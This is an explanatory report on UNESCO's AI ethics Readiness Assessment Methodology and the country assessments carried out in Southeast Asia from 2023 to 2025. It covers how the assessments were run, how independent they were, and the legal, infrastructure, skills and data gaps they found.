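# UNESCO's AI ethics readiness assessments in Southeast Asia, 2023 to 2025

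## What is UNESCO's readiness assessment, and what does it ask a country?

The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a questionnaire about how well prepared a country is to develop, use and govern artificial intelligence ethically, and the name also covers the process of answering it. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, wrote the questionnaire for its member states. The process produces a country report with a diagnosis of the country's laws, institutions, education, economy and infrastructure, followed by policy recommendations. Six Southeast Asian countries have a report: Indonesia, Thailand, Cambodia, Viet Nam, the Philippines and Lao PDR. Outside the region, Kazakhstan started an assessment in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment initiative*.

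### The Recommendation behind it

The questionnaire is based on UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of member states, adopted on 23 November 2021. The Recommendation is non-binding, so member states apply it "on a voluntary basis" and face no penalty for doing nothing.

The Recommendation starts with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. It then lists ten principles, including privacy, human oversight and transparency. The first, on proportionality, rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Recommendation then sets out what governments should do in eleven policy areas, including data, education, gender, health and labour. Some of these requests are vague, but others are specific,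 such as the one that governments should not give AI systems legal personality.

All 193 member states adopted this text, but their ability to carry it out varied widely. In paragraph 49, they acknowledged that they would be at "different stages of readiness", described readiness as "a dynamic status", and committed UNESCO to building a tool that interested countries could use to assess their own readiness. Participation is voluntary. The same paragraph promised a second tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, for judging particular AI systems, whereas the RAM assesses whole countries.

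UNESCO's staff wrote a first draft from desk research, and a group of more than 20 outside experts then worked through it in five subgroups, one for each subject area. UNESCO launched both tools in Prague on 13 December 2022, at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, and published the questionnaire the next year as UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023). The Asian Development Bank's slides, *2021 UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2024), list the two tools alongside an online observatory and a roster of experts whom UNESCO can send to countries.

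### How an assessment runs

The annex to the RAM contains an example work plan that UNESCO wrote for its field offices. Each office can adapt it to local circumstances and its budget.

UNESCO first chooses a country, either because its government has asked or after talks between UNESCO's headquarters and field offices. It then seeks the backing of senior politicians, so that ministries will cooperate with the people collecting answers, while also putting together a national stakeholder team. Ideally the team includes a specialist from UNESCO's regional office, a member of the country's National Commission for UNESCO, a contact in the ministry that handles AI or digital policy, officials from other ministries such as education or research, academics, and people from civil society and business.

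UNESCO is not quite consistent about who answers the questions. According to the main text, an independent consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment with support from the stakeholder team. According to the annex, the team leads, and a local consultant "could be hired" to coordinate the members and consolidate their work. The difference matters because the team includes officials from the ministries whose policies the assessment examines.

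Next comes a national launch event, where politicians show their support, UNESCO trains the team, and everyone agrees on a plan with milestones. Halfway through, there is an optional workshop to find gaps in the answers, and UNESCO may then go back to its senior contacts for data that ministries have been slow to provide. Near the end, a wider group comments on a draft country report at a concluding workshop, where UNESCO also introduces the Ethical Impact Assessment.

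The finished report circulates among national stakeholders, and UNESCO posts it on its observatory. It includes a roadmap, drawn up with the government, that lists institutions to create or strengthen. Governments can later ask for a repeat assessment, and UNESCO keeps the documents from the first round for that purpose. The work plan sets no date for the repeat and does not require governments to respond to the recommendations.

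### The questions

The questionnaire opens with five general questions, including which ministries are responsible for governing AI and whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. The rest covers five dimensions, each with some questions that need a written answer and some figures to look up.

| Dimension | A question for a written answer | A figure to look up |
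|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Can people use the freedom of information act to ask how the public sector uses AI? | Score on the Open Data Inventory |
| Social and cultural | Is there online content to train AI systems in all the country's official languages? | Gender gap in internet use |
| Scientific and educational | Do any courses teach both the technical and the ethical side of AI? | Publications on AI ethics per capita |
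| Economic | Is there a strategy for AI's effect on the labour market? | Share of job vacancies that require AI skills |
| Technical and infrastructural | Does the country take part in setting standards for AI? | Distance to the closest data centre, in kilometres |

The mix of written answers and numbers varies by dimension. The legal dimension is almost all written answers, with only two index scores, while the economic dimension is almost all numbers. Many of the numbers come from datasets maintained by other bodies, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Bank. For infrastructure, UNESCO fills in the figures beforehand and lets the country update them. If a dataset leaves a country out, the team may use local data, even if they are not fully comparable. Some measures are rather arbitrary. One of the two measures of AI talent is the number of Kaggle grandmasters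 per capita, which is presumably close to zero in many countries. Kaggle, a data science competition site, gives that title to its best performers.

Borrowed figures can also mislead. For cybersecurity, UNESCO directs teams to a ranking by the website Comparitech, which reflects things like malware on phones and phishing attacks. UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) gives Thailand's mixed result in that ranking for 2023, then its 2024 score on an ITU index (99.22, seventh in the world), and calls the change a "significant improvement". But the ITU index covers laws, agencies, training and cooperation, so comparing the two results cannot show whether Thailand's cybersecurity improved, though it may well have.

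The RAM does most of its own assessment through written questions. Their sub-questions are meant to go beyond whether a law or policy exists, and nearly all the questions include a sub-question about whether anyone has assessed if it works.

### From question to recommendation: Thailand's AI strategy

Question 2.2.1.1 is about the national AI strategy, a government's official plan for developing, using and governing AI. If a country has one, ten sub-questions follow. The first is whether anyone has assessed how well the strategy works. The next four are whether a diverse team wrote it, whether outsiders had a say, whether it has an ethical component, and whether it refers to human rights. The other five are whether it has a detailed implementation plan, a body in charge, a budget, mandatory impact assessments before deployment in certain domains, and provisions for monitoring and evaluation.

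Thailand's cabinet approved an AI strategy for 2022 to 2027 on 26 July 2022, and a National AI Committee under the prime minister oversees it. UNESCO's readiness assessment covers more than whether such a strategy exists.

According to the UNESCO report's answer to the sub-question about efficacy, Thailand's strategy requires an evaluation before the country moves from one phase to the next. Thailand instead had an annual report, which gave a general overview of achievements but lacked detailed analysis of the plan's limitations, the difficulties in carrying it out and what needed improving. The strategy scheduled the second phase to begin in 2024, a year before the UNESCO report appeared.

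Recommendation 2.1 is therefore that Thailand should set up a monitoring and evaluation mechanism for the strategy in 2025–2026, as a high priority. The National AI Committee could be the body responsible.

The reasoning is easy to follow, and the criticism is more believable because the agency that led the assessment belongs to one of the two ministries that developed the strategy. The proposed remedy is weaker. According to the report, the committee was already responsible for monitoring and evaluating progress, so the proposal amounts to asking it to do that job properly and to judge a strategy that it also runs. The report lists what such a mechanism usually contains (performance indicators, data collection, reporting and feedback) but doesn't choose any indicators for Thailand. The proposal's "high" rating also does little to set it apart, since every recommendation on institutions,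 capacity building and investment has the same rating.

The report also leaves some questions unanswered. Its section on AI policy and regulation does not mention whether the strategy has a budget or whether it requires impact assessments before deployment, so a reader cannot tell if the answer was no or if nobody found out. UNESCO's guidance allows such gaps. Teams should try to answer every question, but they only need enough information to cover each category.

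### Why there is no score

A RAM does not produce an overall score or a ranking of countries. UNESCO says the aim is "not to rank countries against each other" but to encourage exchanges about good practice and what data to collect. It adds, however, that comparing countries on specific topics "might be envisaged".

Two further reasons seem likely, though UNESCO does not give them. An assessment depends on ministries volunteering information, and a ministry that expected to rank near the bottom would have less reason to help. Adding up the answers would also require someone to decide how to weigh distance to a data centre against the lack of a data protection law, and 193 governments seem unlikely to agree on that.

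Oxford Insights, the organisation behind the Government AI Readiness Index, does make such decisions. In the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) assess 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and then six pillars. Readers can compare countries more quickly this way than by reading a set of country reports. In *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, Cruz (2025) reported in a few lines that Thailand stood 32nd, Malaysia 37th, Indonesia 42nd and the Philippines 49th. The Philippines scored 57.76 out of 100, above the regional average of 49.11, but had low marks for AI infrastructure and resilience.

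It is less clear why the Philippines climbed seven places. According to *Data Critique*, a page hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles, the 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars. That edition assessed how ready governments were to use AI in public services. For 2025, Oxford Insights instead assessed how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. The Philippines may therefore have climbed because of something its government did, or because the index now measures something else. Rankings also changed within one edition. China was sixth in the version that Cruz reported in December 2025 and eighth in the version that replaced it in January 2026. Iida and colleagues think its position still "likely understates its true capabilities", since outsiders can see so little of what the Chinese government does.

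The other scored tool has the same name as UNESCO's, "Readiness Assessment Methodology". It is an annex to the Responsible AI Roadmap (2025–2030) of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and is unconnected to UNESCO's questionnaire, though the two cover some of the same subjects. Governments can use it to assess themselves against 40 criteria, ten in each of four pillars. A yes usually earns 3 points, an announced measure or inconclusive evidence earns 1.5, and a no earns 0. The total for each pillar, out of 30, places the country in one of three tiers: Emerging, Promising or Advanced. ASEAN does not score any country in the Roadmap and, like UNESCO, says it does not aim to rank countries.

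In the Roadmap, the points have a practical use because the proposed actions differ by tier. An Emerging country should write a national AI strategy and name a body to coordinate it, while an Advanced one should adapt the governance frameworks it already has. A government can therefore use its answers to work out what to do next without a consultant. The scheme also requires an entry for every criterion, so missing evidence is recorded as 1.5 points, whereas a RAM team can leave the matter out.

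The scoring is rough, though. Emerging ends at 10 points and Promising begins at 11, but scores move in steps of 1.5, so a country with 10.5 points fits neither category. One criterion gives full marks for signing up to at least one international agreement on AI ethics, such as the UNESCO Recommendation. Every ASEAN country is a UNESCO member and would presumably get the 3 points, so the criterion would not distinguish between them. None of the 40 criteria covers whether anyone has evaluated the national strategy. Thailand would earn points for having a strategy and a committee, but its total would not reflect the gap found through UNESCO's sub-question.

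That is the best argument for the RAM's use of written answers. A written answer can record that a policy exists and that nobody knows if it works, and it can lead to a proposal about that particular policy. But written answers are harder to compare between countries and over time. If Thailand repeats the assessment, its officials will be able to compare single figures, such as the share of people using the internet. For laws and policies, they will have to compare two pieces of prose, with no total score to show overall movement and no guarantee that the second team will answer the same questions as the first. Progress will be easiest to judge where a recommendation was concrete enough to check by itself. For example, the recommendation on evaluating the strategy can be checked by whether Thailand has published a proper evaluation by the end of 2026.

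## Which Southeast Asian countries completed an assessment, and who carried it out?

Seven Southeast Asian countries have reports: the six already named and Timor-Leste, whose report dates from 2025. Malaysia appears to have begun an assessment but not published a report. Nothing suggests that Singapore, Brunei or Myanmar has started one.

| Country | Start | Report launched | Lead body | Funder | Consultation |
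|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 27 May 2024 | Presented 4 October 2024, published February 2025 | Ministry of Communication and Informatics (Kominfo) | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | Over 500 people in five regions |
| Thailand | – | June 2025 | National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC) and its parent agency, NSTDA | European Union, with support from the ITU | Over 30 institutions |
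| Cambodia | – | By 3 July 2025 | Ministry of Post and Telecommunications and its academy, CADT | – | A workshop, then two weeks for comments |
| Timor-Leste | By 2024 | 2025 | Ministry of Transport and Communications, with the contractor Catalpa | – | Online survey of 120 people, session with 25 young people, other workshops |
| Viet Nam | August 2024 | 27 October 2025 | – | – | – |
| Philippines | After May 2024 | Handed over 28 November 2025 | – | European Union, according to the call for experts | – |
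| Lao PDR | January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | Ministry of Technology and Communications (co-hosted the launch) | – | – |

A dash means unknown. The consultation figures count different things, so they can't show which country consulted most widely.

### Indonesia's fast track and the slower assessments

Indonesia went first. UNESCO and Kominfo, the communications ministry, had been preparing since early 2024, after the ministry issued a circular on AI ethics, according to Green Network's *UNESCO dan Kominfo Luncurkan Alat Ukur Kesiapan Penerapan AI* (2024). They launched the assessment in Jakarta on 27 May (Rumah Pemilu, *Unesco Launches Instrument for Assessment of a Country’s AI Readiness*). According to Damazo-Santos's *Indonesia launches fast-tracked Unesco assessment of AI readiness* (2024), an assessment usually takes six months, but Indonesia wanted to finish by September.

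It missed that target by a few days. The ministry and UNESCO presented the report in South Jakarta on 4 October, according to OpenGov Asia's *AI Readiness* (2024). In a press release the following week, UNESCO (2024) called Indonesia the first country in Southeast Asia to complete the exercise, but added that the report was now open for review by invited stakeholders, so the exercise was not quite complete. UNESCO published the report in February 2025, during the week of the AI Action Summit in Paris, as Wibawa (2025) noted in *Are we ready for AI research in Indonesia?* The fast track took just over four months to produce a report for review and more than eight to make one public.

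Despite the hurry, Indonesia consulted people well beyond the capital. UNESCO counted more than 500 participants in five regions, "from Aceh to Bali". People in rural areas were mainly worried about jobs, while those in cities talked more about using AI responsibly, a difference that workshops in Jakarta alone could easily have missed.

Cambodia finished its first draft even faster. According to UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report Cambodia* (2025), the ministry and its academy completed it in less than two months, "even with several holidays". They then held a workshop with people from government, industry and academia, and gave participants two weeks to comment. The launch date is unclear, but the report was public by 3 July 2025, when the online library Open Development Myanmar uploaded it.

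The other countries with known dates took longer. Viet Nam began in August 2024 and launched UNESCO's *Viet Nam Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* fourteen months later. Lao PDR began in January 2025 and held a launch workshop with around 250 participants a year later, according to KPL's *Lao PDR sets course for National AI Strategy* (2026). Those participants came to hear the results, so they don't count as people consulted for the assessment. UNESCO's *LAO P.D.R. Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* is dated 2025, the year before the launch.

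The gap between plan and outcome was even wider in the Philippines. UNESCO (2024) invited proposals from lead experts by 20 May 2024, for a contract of one to six months. The expert was to deliver a diagnosis by the end of the second month and a summary of the consultations by the end of the third. The finished report was handed over eighteen months after the deadline for proposals. It is unclear when the expert started, so hiring may have taken up some of that time.

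Six months therefore looks optimistic if it includes publication. The three countries with known start and publication dates (Indonesia, Viet Nam and Lao PDR) all took longer. UNESCO still planned a similar schedule in July 2025, when it advertised for an organisation to run Ukraine's assessment. In that tender, *Organization to complete the RAM and multistakeholder consultation* (2025), the launch event is due by the end of the fifth month. Delays matter because much of the report describes current laws and policies, which can change while a draft waits for approval.

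### The Bangkok forum

UNESCO held its third Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Bangkok in June 2025, the same month Thailand's report came out. Indonesia had already published its report, while Viet Nam, the Philippines and Lao PDR had not yet launched theirs.

The United States and China sent no government delegations to the three-day event, according to The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025). That left more room for Southeast Asian governments and others from the "global south", including Zambia and Zimbabwe. Irakli Khodeli, who works on AI ethics at UNESCO, told the newspaper that countries had different priorities for now.

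Nezar Patria, Indonesia's deputy minister of communication and digital affairs, presented his country's findings on 25 June at a session about what countries should do after a readiness assessment (ANTARA, *Indonesia shares AI-RAM insights at UNESCO Global Forum*, 2025). He said workshops in Jakarta, Aceh, Balikpapan and Makassar had helped people reach a shared understanding of what different groups needed.

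He also objected that the RAM concentrates on adopting technology, and said Indonesia needed a further assessment of its readiness for "digital technology sovereignty", presumably meaning how far it can avoid depending on foreign suppliers. This is a slightly odd description of a questionnaire about ethics, but the government had completed the whole process and still had an important question for its own planning unanswered.

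Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, also joined a discussion on AI readiness, according to The Sun's *Malaysia boosts ASEAN digital tech and AI collaboration at UNESCO forum* (2025). He spoke about his country's progress, though Malaysia had no published report to compare with Indonesia's. Ministers seem to have used the forum to exchange experiences, which is useful but much less systematic than comparing countries' answers to the same questions.

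### Timor-Leste, Malaysia and the rest of the region

Timor-Leste was on UNESCO's list of participating countries in 2024, according to Media India Group's *UNESCO to support over 50 nations in designing Ethical AI Policy*, and has since completed its assessment. Catalpa, an organisation that works on digital projects in developing countries, carried it out with the transport and communications ministry, the government technology agency TIC Timor, and UNESCO. Catalpa's own account, *Co-designing Timor-Leste’s Path to Inclusive AI*, describes workshops, focus groups and a session led by young people.

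That consultation involved few people. Vota (2026), in *Timor-Leste Youth Are AI-Fluent and AI-Unready at the Same Time*, traces the UNESCO report's finding that 55% of respondents used AI every day to an online survey of 120 people, aimed at groups such as public servants, professionals, students and researchers. Only about a third of the population is online, so the survey could not reach most Timorese, and Vota notes that the report never presents the sample as representative. The separate session with 25 young people could bring out concerns that a survey would miss, but it could not fix the sampling problem.

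Malaysia's case is less clear. In mid-2024 UNESCO (2024) advertised for a lead expert there, with a deadline of 3 July. The post had European Union support and almost the same terms as the one in the Philippines. On 21 July 2025, Gobind told parliament that the National AI Office "plays a key role in conducting national self-assessments based on the RAM framework", according to Twentytwo13's *Cooperation with other nations, international bodies allows Malaysia to be involved* (2025).

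Malaysia had most likely begun an assessment but not finished it by then. The minister could also have been describing one of the office's standing duties rather than work already under way. UNESCO advertised research led by an outside expert, which differs somewhat from a self-assessment by a government office. Neither UNESCO nor the Malaysian government appears to have published a country report.

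Singapore, Brunei and Myanmar appear not to have carried out an assessment. None of the three has a report, and the best evidence is a January 2026 article by KPL, the Lao state news agency, which said that eight countries in Southeast Asia were using UNESCO's tools to inform their AI policies. KPL did not name them, but the seven countries with reports plus Malaysia would make eight, leaving out only these three of the region's eleven countries. The inference is uncertain because "tools" could include the Ethical Impact Assessment as well as the RAM.

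### How independent were the assessments?

Although the main text of UNESCO's methodology calls for an independent assessor, government bodies led the work in Thailand and Cambodia.

NECTEC and NSTDA ran Thailand's assessment on behalf of the Ministry of Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation, which co-wrote the AI strategy under review. NSTDA had also issued some of the country's AI ethics guidelines, which the assessment covered. In the preface to UNESCO's Thai report, the ministry's permanent secretary lists supporting the strategy's implementation as the first objective. This is a reasonable aim for a ministry, but it is different from evaluating whether the strategy was good.

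The Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), a policy think tank, worked on Thailand's consultations, policy analysis and recommendations. This gave outsiders a role in the part of the report where a ministry might be most tempted to judge itself leniently. The published criticism of how Thailand evaluated its strategy suggests that the arrangement allowed unwelcome findings.

Cambodia had less separation between the assessors and the assessed. The Ministry of Post and Telecommunications and CADT led the work, coordinated the stakeholders and provided the inputs for the questionnaire. After the workshop and the comment period, the CADT team and UNESCO validated the final answers. UNESCO's Cambodian report lists the outside experts' role as "supporters rather than primary researchers" among the reasons for the project's success.

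The report's two forewords are also almost identical. Chea Vandeth, the minister of post and telecommunications, signed one, and Lidia Brito, UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, signed the other. The minister's version includes the phrase "we share at UNESCO" and says it was a pleasure to work with the Government of Cambodia. The general passages about AI and the RAM also appear in Brito's foreword to the Thai report. Readers therefore can't treat the two Cambodian forewords as separate endorsements, though none of this shows that anyone altered the findings.

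There is a good case for letting officials lead. Ministries hold much of the information that the RAM requires, and an outside consultant may struggle to get it. A ministry that has spent months on the answers also has more reason to use them, and its staff learn from the work. According to Cambodia's report, the first draft came quickly because the ministry had a clear mandate, and leaving the answers to institutions strengthened their commitment to the process.

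But official leadership solved only part of the access problem. The same report describes overlapping ministerial responsibilities and "political tensions" that sometimes delayed the collection of information. A lead ministry can provide its own files more easily than it can obtain another ministry's. Its involvement did not keep all criticism out of the report, whose chapter on recommendations opens by stating that Cambodia "lags in developing its AI ecosystem and governance".

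Thailand's team gathered views from over 30 institutions in government, universities, business and civil society through surveys, interviews and meetings. Consultation gives outsiders another way to challenge an official account and makes it harder for one agency to present its own view as the country's. How much harder depends on how the team uses the comments, and the number of institutions consulted doesn't show whether any criticism changed the text.

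Funding is less of a concern. Where the funder is known, the European Union or an American foundation paid for the assessment, not the government being assessed.

Elsewhere UNESCO planned for more outside control of the research. Indonesia had a national expert team working with Kominfo, and Timor-Leste had Catalpa. In the Philippines, the lead expert was to oversee all the research and lead the writing under the supervision of UNESCO's Jakarta office. This arrangement is closer to the methodology's main text and probably better for a report that has to include criticism of a ministry's own policies.

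UNESCO still has a stake in the outcome because it also offers governments help after an assessment. The Cambodian report lists it among the potential partners for finalising the national AI strategy. UNESCO may well be a sensible choice, but it is awkward for an outside expert working under its supervision to suggest that a country look elsewhere for help.

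## What gaps did the six reports find?

UNESCO's assessments found gaps in infrastructure in all six countries and poor coordination of AI policy in at least five. The countries differed most in how far they had developed their AI policies. Thailand and Viet Nam each had a national AI strategy but struggled to enforce or evaluate their plans. Indonesia had also published a national plan in 2020, and the Philippines in 2021. Cambodia and Lao PDR were still drafting theirs, so many of the RAM's questions were about laws or policies that did not exist yet.

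The reports also describe conditions at different times. Indonesia's report dates from 2024, Cambodia's assessment was due to run from November 2024 to March 2025, and Thailand's report includes material from May 2025.

### Laws

Thailand, Cambodia and Lao PDR had no AI-specific statute when UNESCO assessed them. Indonesia and the Philippines appear not to have had one either. Viet Nam came closest. In 2025 it enacted a Personal Data Protection Law and a Digital Industry Law with a chapter on AI, according to Truong (2025). But UNESCO found that the country's rules were still largely policy, and that ways of holding people to account were unfinished.

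Viet Nam's science ministry led the country's assessment. Trịnh (2026), an official there, similarly reports in *Đánh giá mức độ sẵn sàng về trí tuệ nhân tạo (AI)* that the country had fairly complete laws on cybersecurity, data and digital government, but that its rules on AI ethics were scattered among them and no specialised body supervised compliance.

Thailand relied mainly on soft law, meaning guidelines that carry no legal penalty. Several agencies had written guidelines for audiences such as company executives and researchers. UNESCO's Thai report found that few platforms had adopted the digital ministry's guidelines, especially among small and medium-sized ones, because nothing required or rewarded adoption. One binding rule, a 2022 decree, requires digital platforms to disclose the main parameters of their algorithms.

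Thailand also has a 2019 data protection act that lets people see, correct and delete their data, but it gives no explicit right to refuse a decision made by a machine. Someone whose loan application an algorithm rejected could complain about how the lender handled their data, but would have no clear right under the act to have a person decide instead. Few Thais seem to know the act well enough to use it. In a survey that UNESCO cites, 87.8% of people had heard of it and 3.72% understood it well.

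Older Thai laws fill some of the gap. Producers may be strictly liable for an unsafe product that contains AI, and a company that hides from customers that they are talking to a machine may be breaking consumer law. Nobody had formally evaluated how well these laws work for harm caused by AI, and nobody was counting the court cases.

Cambodia's data protection law was still a draft, but it was stricter in some ways than Thailand's act. Its drafters had followed the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. They included a right to object to data processing and made impact assessments compulsory where the risks are high, whereas Thailand's regulator only recommends such assessments.

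The Cambodian draft, however, covered only private bodies, so government departments could process personal data without following it. Cambodia also had no access-to-information law that people could use to ask how the government uses AI. The two gaps are worse together, because the state could use people's data without these limits and people would have no reliable way to find out. According to UNESCO's Cambodian report, the draft also lacked a compensation scheme for data breaches, and it was uncertain whether the regulator would be a separate body or the post and telecommunications ministry.

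The harm was probably small at the time, since the Cambodian government had only a few AI pilot projects. But these duties would be much easier to write into law before ministries come to depend on AI.

Lao PDR had laws on data protection and cybercrime but, according to UNESCO's Lao report, none on algorithmic transparency, accountability or redress. Recent constitutional amendments mention AI, but UNESCO wanted clearer legal mechanisms to give those mentions effect.

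### Coordination, procurement and testing

In Cambodia, the overlapping responsibilities that had slowed the assessment were also a problem for AI policy. The team had to divide the RAM's questions among 21 public bodies, with 137 going to the post and telecommunications ministry alone. In April 2025 the government gave that ministry the lead on AI governance and infrastructure, the industry and science ministry the lead on research, and the education ministry the lead on AI education. UNESCO still warned that ministries could compete when they should cooperate.

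Lao PDR had a similar problem. Burkhanov, the UN's resident coordinator there, said in an undated speech, *Remarks at Capacity Building Programme on AI Governance*, that ministries, universities and businesses often wrote separate digital or AI strategies with little coordination. The Philippine assessment found that agencies made policy in isolation from one another. Viet Nam had no central body to coordinate AI, and Truong links this to fragmented implementation.

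A central body may not be enough, though. Thailand's National AI Committee brought together more than 40 agencies and other organisations, but UNESCO still described implementation as fragmented. It also thought the private sector had too few seats.

Weak coordination could affect ordinary people through public procurement, which determines the AI systems a government uses on them. Thai agencies need approval from a special committee for computer projects above 100 million baht. The committee assesses technical feasibility and financial efficiency, but not effects on human rights. Agencies can also buy digital products from registered suppliers through a faster route, for which certification covers only technical standards. Cambodia's general procurement laws had no provisions on AI. Viet Nam presumably had a similar gap, since UNESCO recommended that it introduce ethical rules for buying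 AI.

Neither Thailand nor Cambodia required public bodies to tell people when AI plays a part in a decision about them. This undermines other protections, because people can't challenge the use of a system they don't know about.

Thailand also had no established framework for testing, auditing or certifying AI systems. It had adopted three international standards, including one on trustworthiness and one on measuring how well a system classifies things. But an official checking a supplier's claim that its system was fair would still have had no national procedure to follow. Cambodia was further behind and did not take part in the relevant international standards committees, even as an observer.

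### Skills and research

The best-known figure in the Thai report is a shortage of 80,000 AI professionals. It comes from the higher education ministry, and UNESCO cites a 2024 announcement of the ministry's own AI training programme as the source. The report also describes demand for AI skills as limited and includes a count by the think tank TDRI, which found 22,800 AI-related job postings between April 2024 and March 2025. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, since employers may not advertise every job they want to fill, but the 80,000 is better treated as the ministry's rough estimate.

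It is also unclear how much training has helped. Thailand's Super AI Engineer programme had enrolled over 43,000 people, but at the end of 2024 the country's Big Data Institute counted about 700 people in specialist AI roles, out of roughly 32,000 working in data, AI and IT. The institute may have defined AI roles narrowly, or most participants may have taken beginners' courses. UNESCO found little information on the quality or results of the training.

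Figures from the other countries measure different things. Indonesia's assessment estimated a need for 9 million tech workers by 2030, a category far broader than AI specialists. *Vietnam set to become a regional AI powerhouse* (Ngo, 2025) puts Viet Nam's existing workforce at about 300 AI researchers with doctorates, 5,000 AI engineers and 7,000 AI specialists. Cambodia had no data for any of the RAM's labour market questions. The countries' shortages therefore can't be compared, though all of these governments have reason to think they need more skilled people.

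Research spending and basic access are a little easier to compare, at least for the four countries below.

| Measure | Thailand | Viet Nam | Cambodia | Lao PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D as a share of GDP | 1.21% (2021) | 0.42% (2021) | 0.09% (2022) | Under 1% (undated) |
| People using the internet | 89.5% (2024) | – | 60.7% (2023) | Over 64% (2023) |
| Internet in primary schools | 99.9% (2024) | – | 4.6% (2022) | About 5% (undated) |

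A dash means unknown. The Vietnamese figure is UNESCO's, as cited in *越南人工智能产业报告* (2026), a Chinese study of Vietnam's AI industry. The Lao figures are from Burkhanov's speech, and he did not attribute them to the assessment. The Cambodian figure for schools covers pupils who went online for their lessons, while the Thai and Lao figures cover schools with an internet connection.

UNESCO's Thai report attributes the country's limited AI research to low R&D spending. Thailand produced 18 AI publications per million people in 2023, or around 1,300 papers. Vietnamese researchers published more than 4,000 that year, according to Ngo, although Viet Nam had spent about a third as much of its GDP on R&D as Thailand in 2021. The counts may come from different databases, so the true difference could be smaller, but low spending still seems to be only part of the explanation. In Viet Nam, UNESCO was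 concerned about the quality of the research and wanted more high-impact work rather than simply more papers.

In Lao PDR, university departments for computer science and software engineering were small and rarely worked with other disciplines. According to Burkhanov, only 1% of the workforce worked in information and communication technology.

### Infrastructure

All six countries had infrastructure problems, but the problems differed. Most Thais are online, and the country's fixed broadband is fast, averaging about 238 megabits per second in 2024. But Thailand lacked computing capacity outside the capital. It had 0.59 data centres per million people nationwide, with 33 in Bangkok and nine in the rest of the country.

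Viet Nam also seems to be short of computing power. According to the Chinese study, Oxford Insights gave the country 10.66 for computing in its 2025 index, compared with 88.05 for governance. Trịnh lists other weaknesses from UNESCO's own assessment: data sharing, connections between government systems and the sustainability of digital infrastructure.

In Cambodia, 4G or similar mobile networks covered 93.1% of the population, but only 56.7% reported using the internet in 2022. Lack of coverage was therefore not the main obstacle for most people who were offline. Cost or lack of skills might be, but UNESCO's figures are not enough to establish this. Researchers were short of computing power. In a survey of 100 Cambodian institutions, 11% had their own graphics processors, the chips that most AI training depends on, and most of those were banks and other financial institutions.

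Lao PDR needed data centres, reliable networks and better cybersecurity. Budget shortfalls also made it harder to keep its existing online government services running. Indonesia's main difficulty was uneven connectivity across the country. The Philippine assessment found weak infrastructure, consistent with the country's later low score for infrastructure in the Oxford Insights index.

Because of these differences, a policy that works in one country may not work in a neighbouring one. A large new data centre might help Thai researchers a lot, but it would do little for a Lao primary school with no internet connection.

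### Inclusion, languages and the environment

Thailand has 62 ethnolinguistic groups, but the state produces its official documents and data in Central Thai, so developers have little material for building AI in the other languages. Universities had begun collecting some for regional dialects. Cambodia's digital academy had gathered about 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Khmer text, which is very little by the standards of large language models. Native Lao researchers had only a small part in building Lao datasets and language tools, and UNESCO was concerned that the results might miss local dialects and norms.

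In Thailand, women made up 16.7% of software developers in a survey from 2022 and 2023. In Cambodia, they made up 8.44% of graduates in information and communication technology, although girls did better than boys in science and reading at school. This suggests that the obstacle arises after school or in the choice of degree, and has little to do with ability. Trịnh reports that disabled people and ethnic minorities in Viet Nam had little real part in the design and use of AI.

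None of the four countries with detailed findings had a policy aimed specifically at AI's environmental impact. According to Ngo, Viet Nam's AI strategy had no sustainability goals, and its 2020 environmental law did not account for the energy used by data centres and AI training. The gap may be most urgent in Thailand, where fossil fuels made up 58% of the energy mix and investors applied in 2024 to put 240 billion baht into data centres and cloud services.

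### How reliable are the figures?

The reports' findings on law are mostly reliable because anyone can read an act and check whether it contains a right. The numbers need more care because some of those taken from other sources were already old when the reports came out.

UNESCO's report on Cambodia gives the country 42 out of 100 in the 2024 Open Data Inventory, which rates how complete and accessible a country's official statistics are, but the footnote links to the 2022 results. Thailand's score of 48 is from 2022, and the Thai report says the inventory covers 195 countries. The Cambodian report ranks Cambodia among 198, so its score may well be from 2024. Because the two scores may come from different years, the six-point difference is weak evidence that Thailand was ahead when the reports appeared.

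Other Cambodian figures were much older. Those for internet use in towns (40%) and villages (30%) dated from 2017, as UNESCO acknowledged. The report also repeated a 2016 estimate that technology put 56% of jobs in five Southeast Asian countries at risk over two decades. That estimate predates today's generative AI, so it is of little use to the government in judging which jobs are at risk now.

Missing data were a bigger problem in Cambodia than old data. The section on the labour market was empty, and there were no figures for how much companies spent on AI or how much the public sector used it. UNESCO acknowledged that many of the sources it had suggested contained no relevant Cambodian data. This lack of data is itself a finding, because a government that doesn't know how many people work in AI will struggle to plan their training.

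Publication counts also vary by database. One lists 406 Cambodian AI publications over a decade and another lists 313. The second classes 77 of its 313 as work on AI ethics, while UNESCO's Thai report cites a database with only one or two ethics papers from Thai institutions. Cambodia is very unlikely to have produced that much more AI ethics research than Thailand, so the databases almost certainly differ in what they include and how they label it.

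Some of the Thai report's interpretations are too generous as well. It describes "steady improvement" in online public participation, but Thailand's score on the UN index fell from 0.784 in 2022 to 0.7534 in 2024. The report also gives the share of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as 29.04% for 2022, 31.74% for 2023 and 23.11% for 2024. It doesn't explain the drop, which may come from a change of source. Its summary uses the 2022 figure to say that Thailand was ahead of Britain and Australia. The report also lists Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, among the achievements of Thailand's AI sector.

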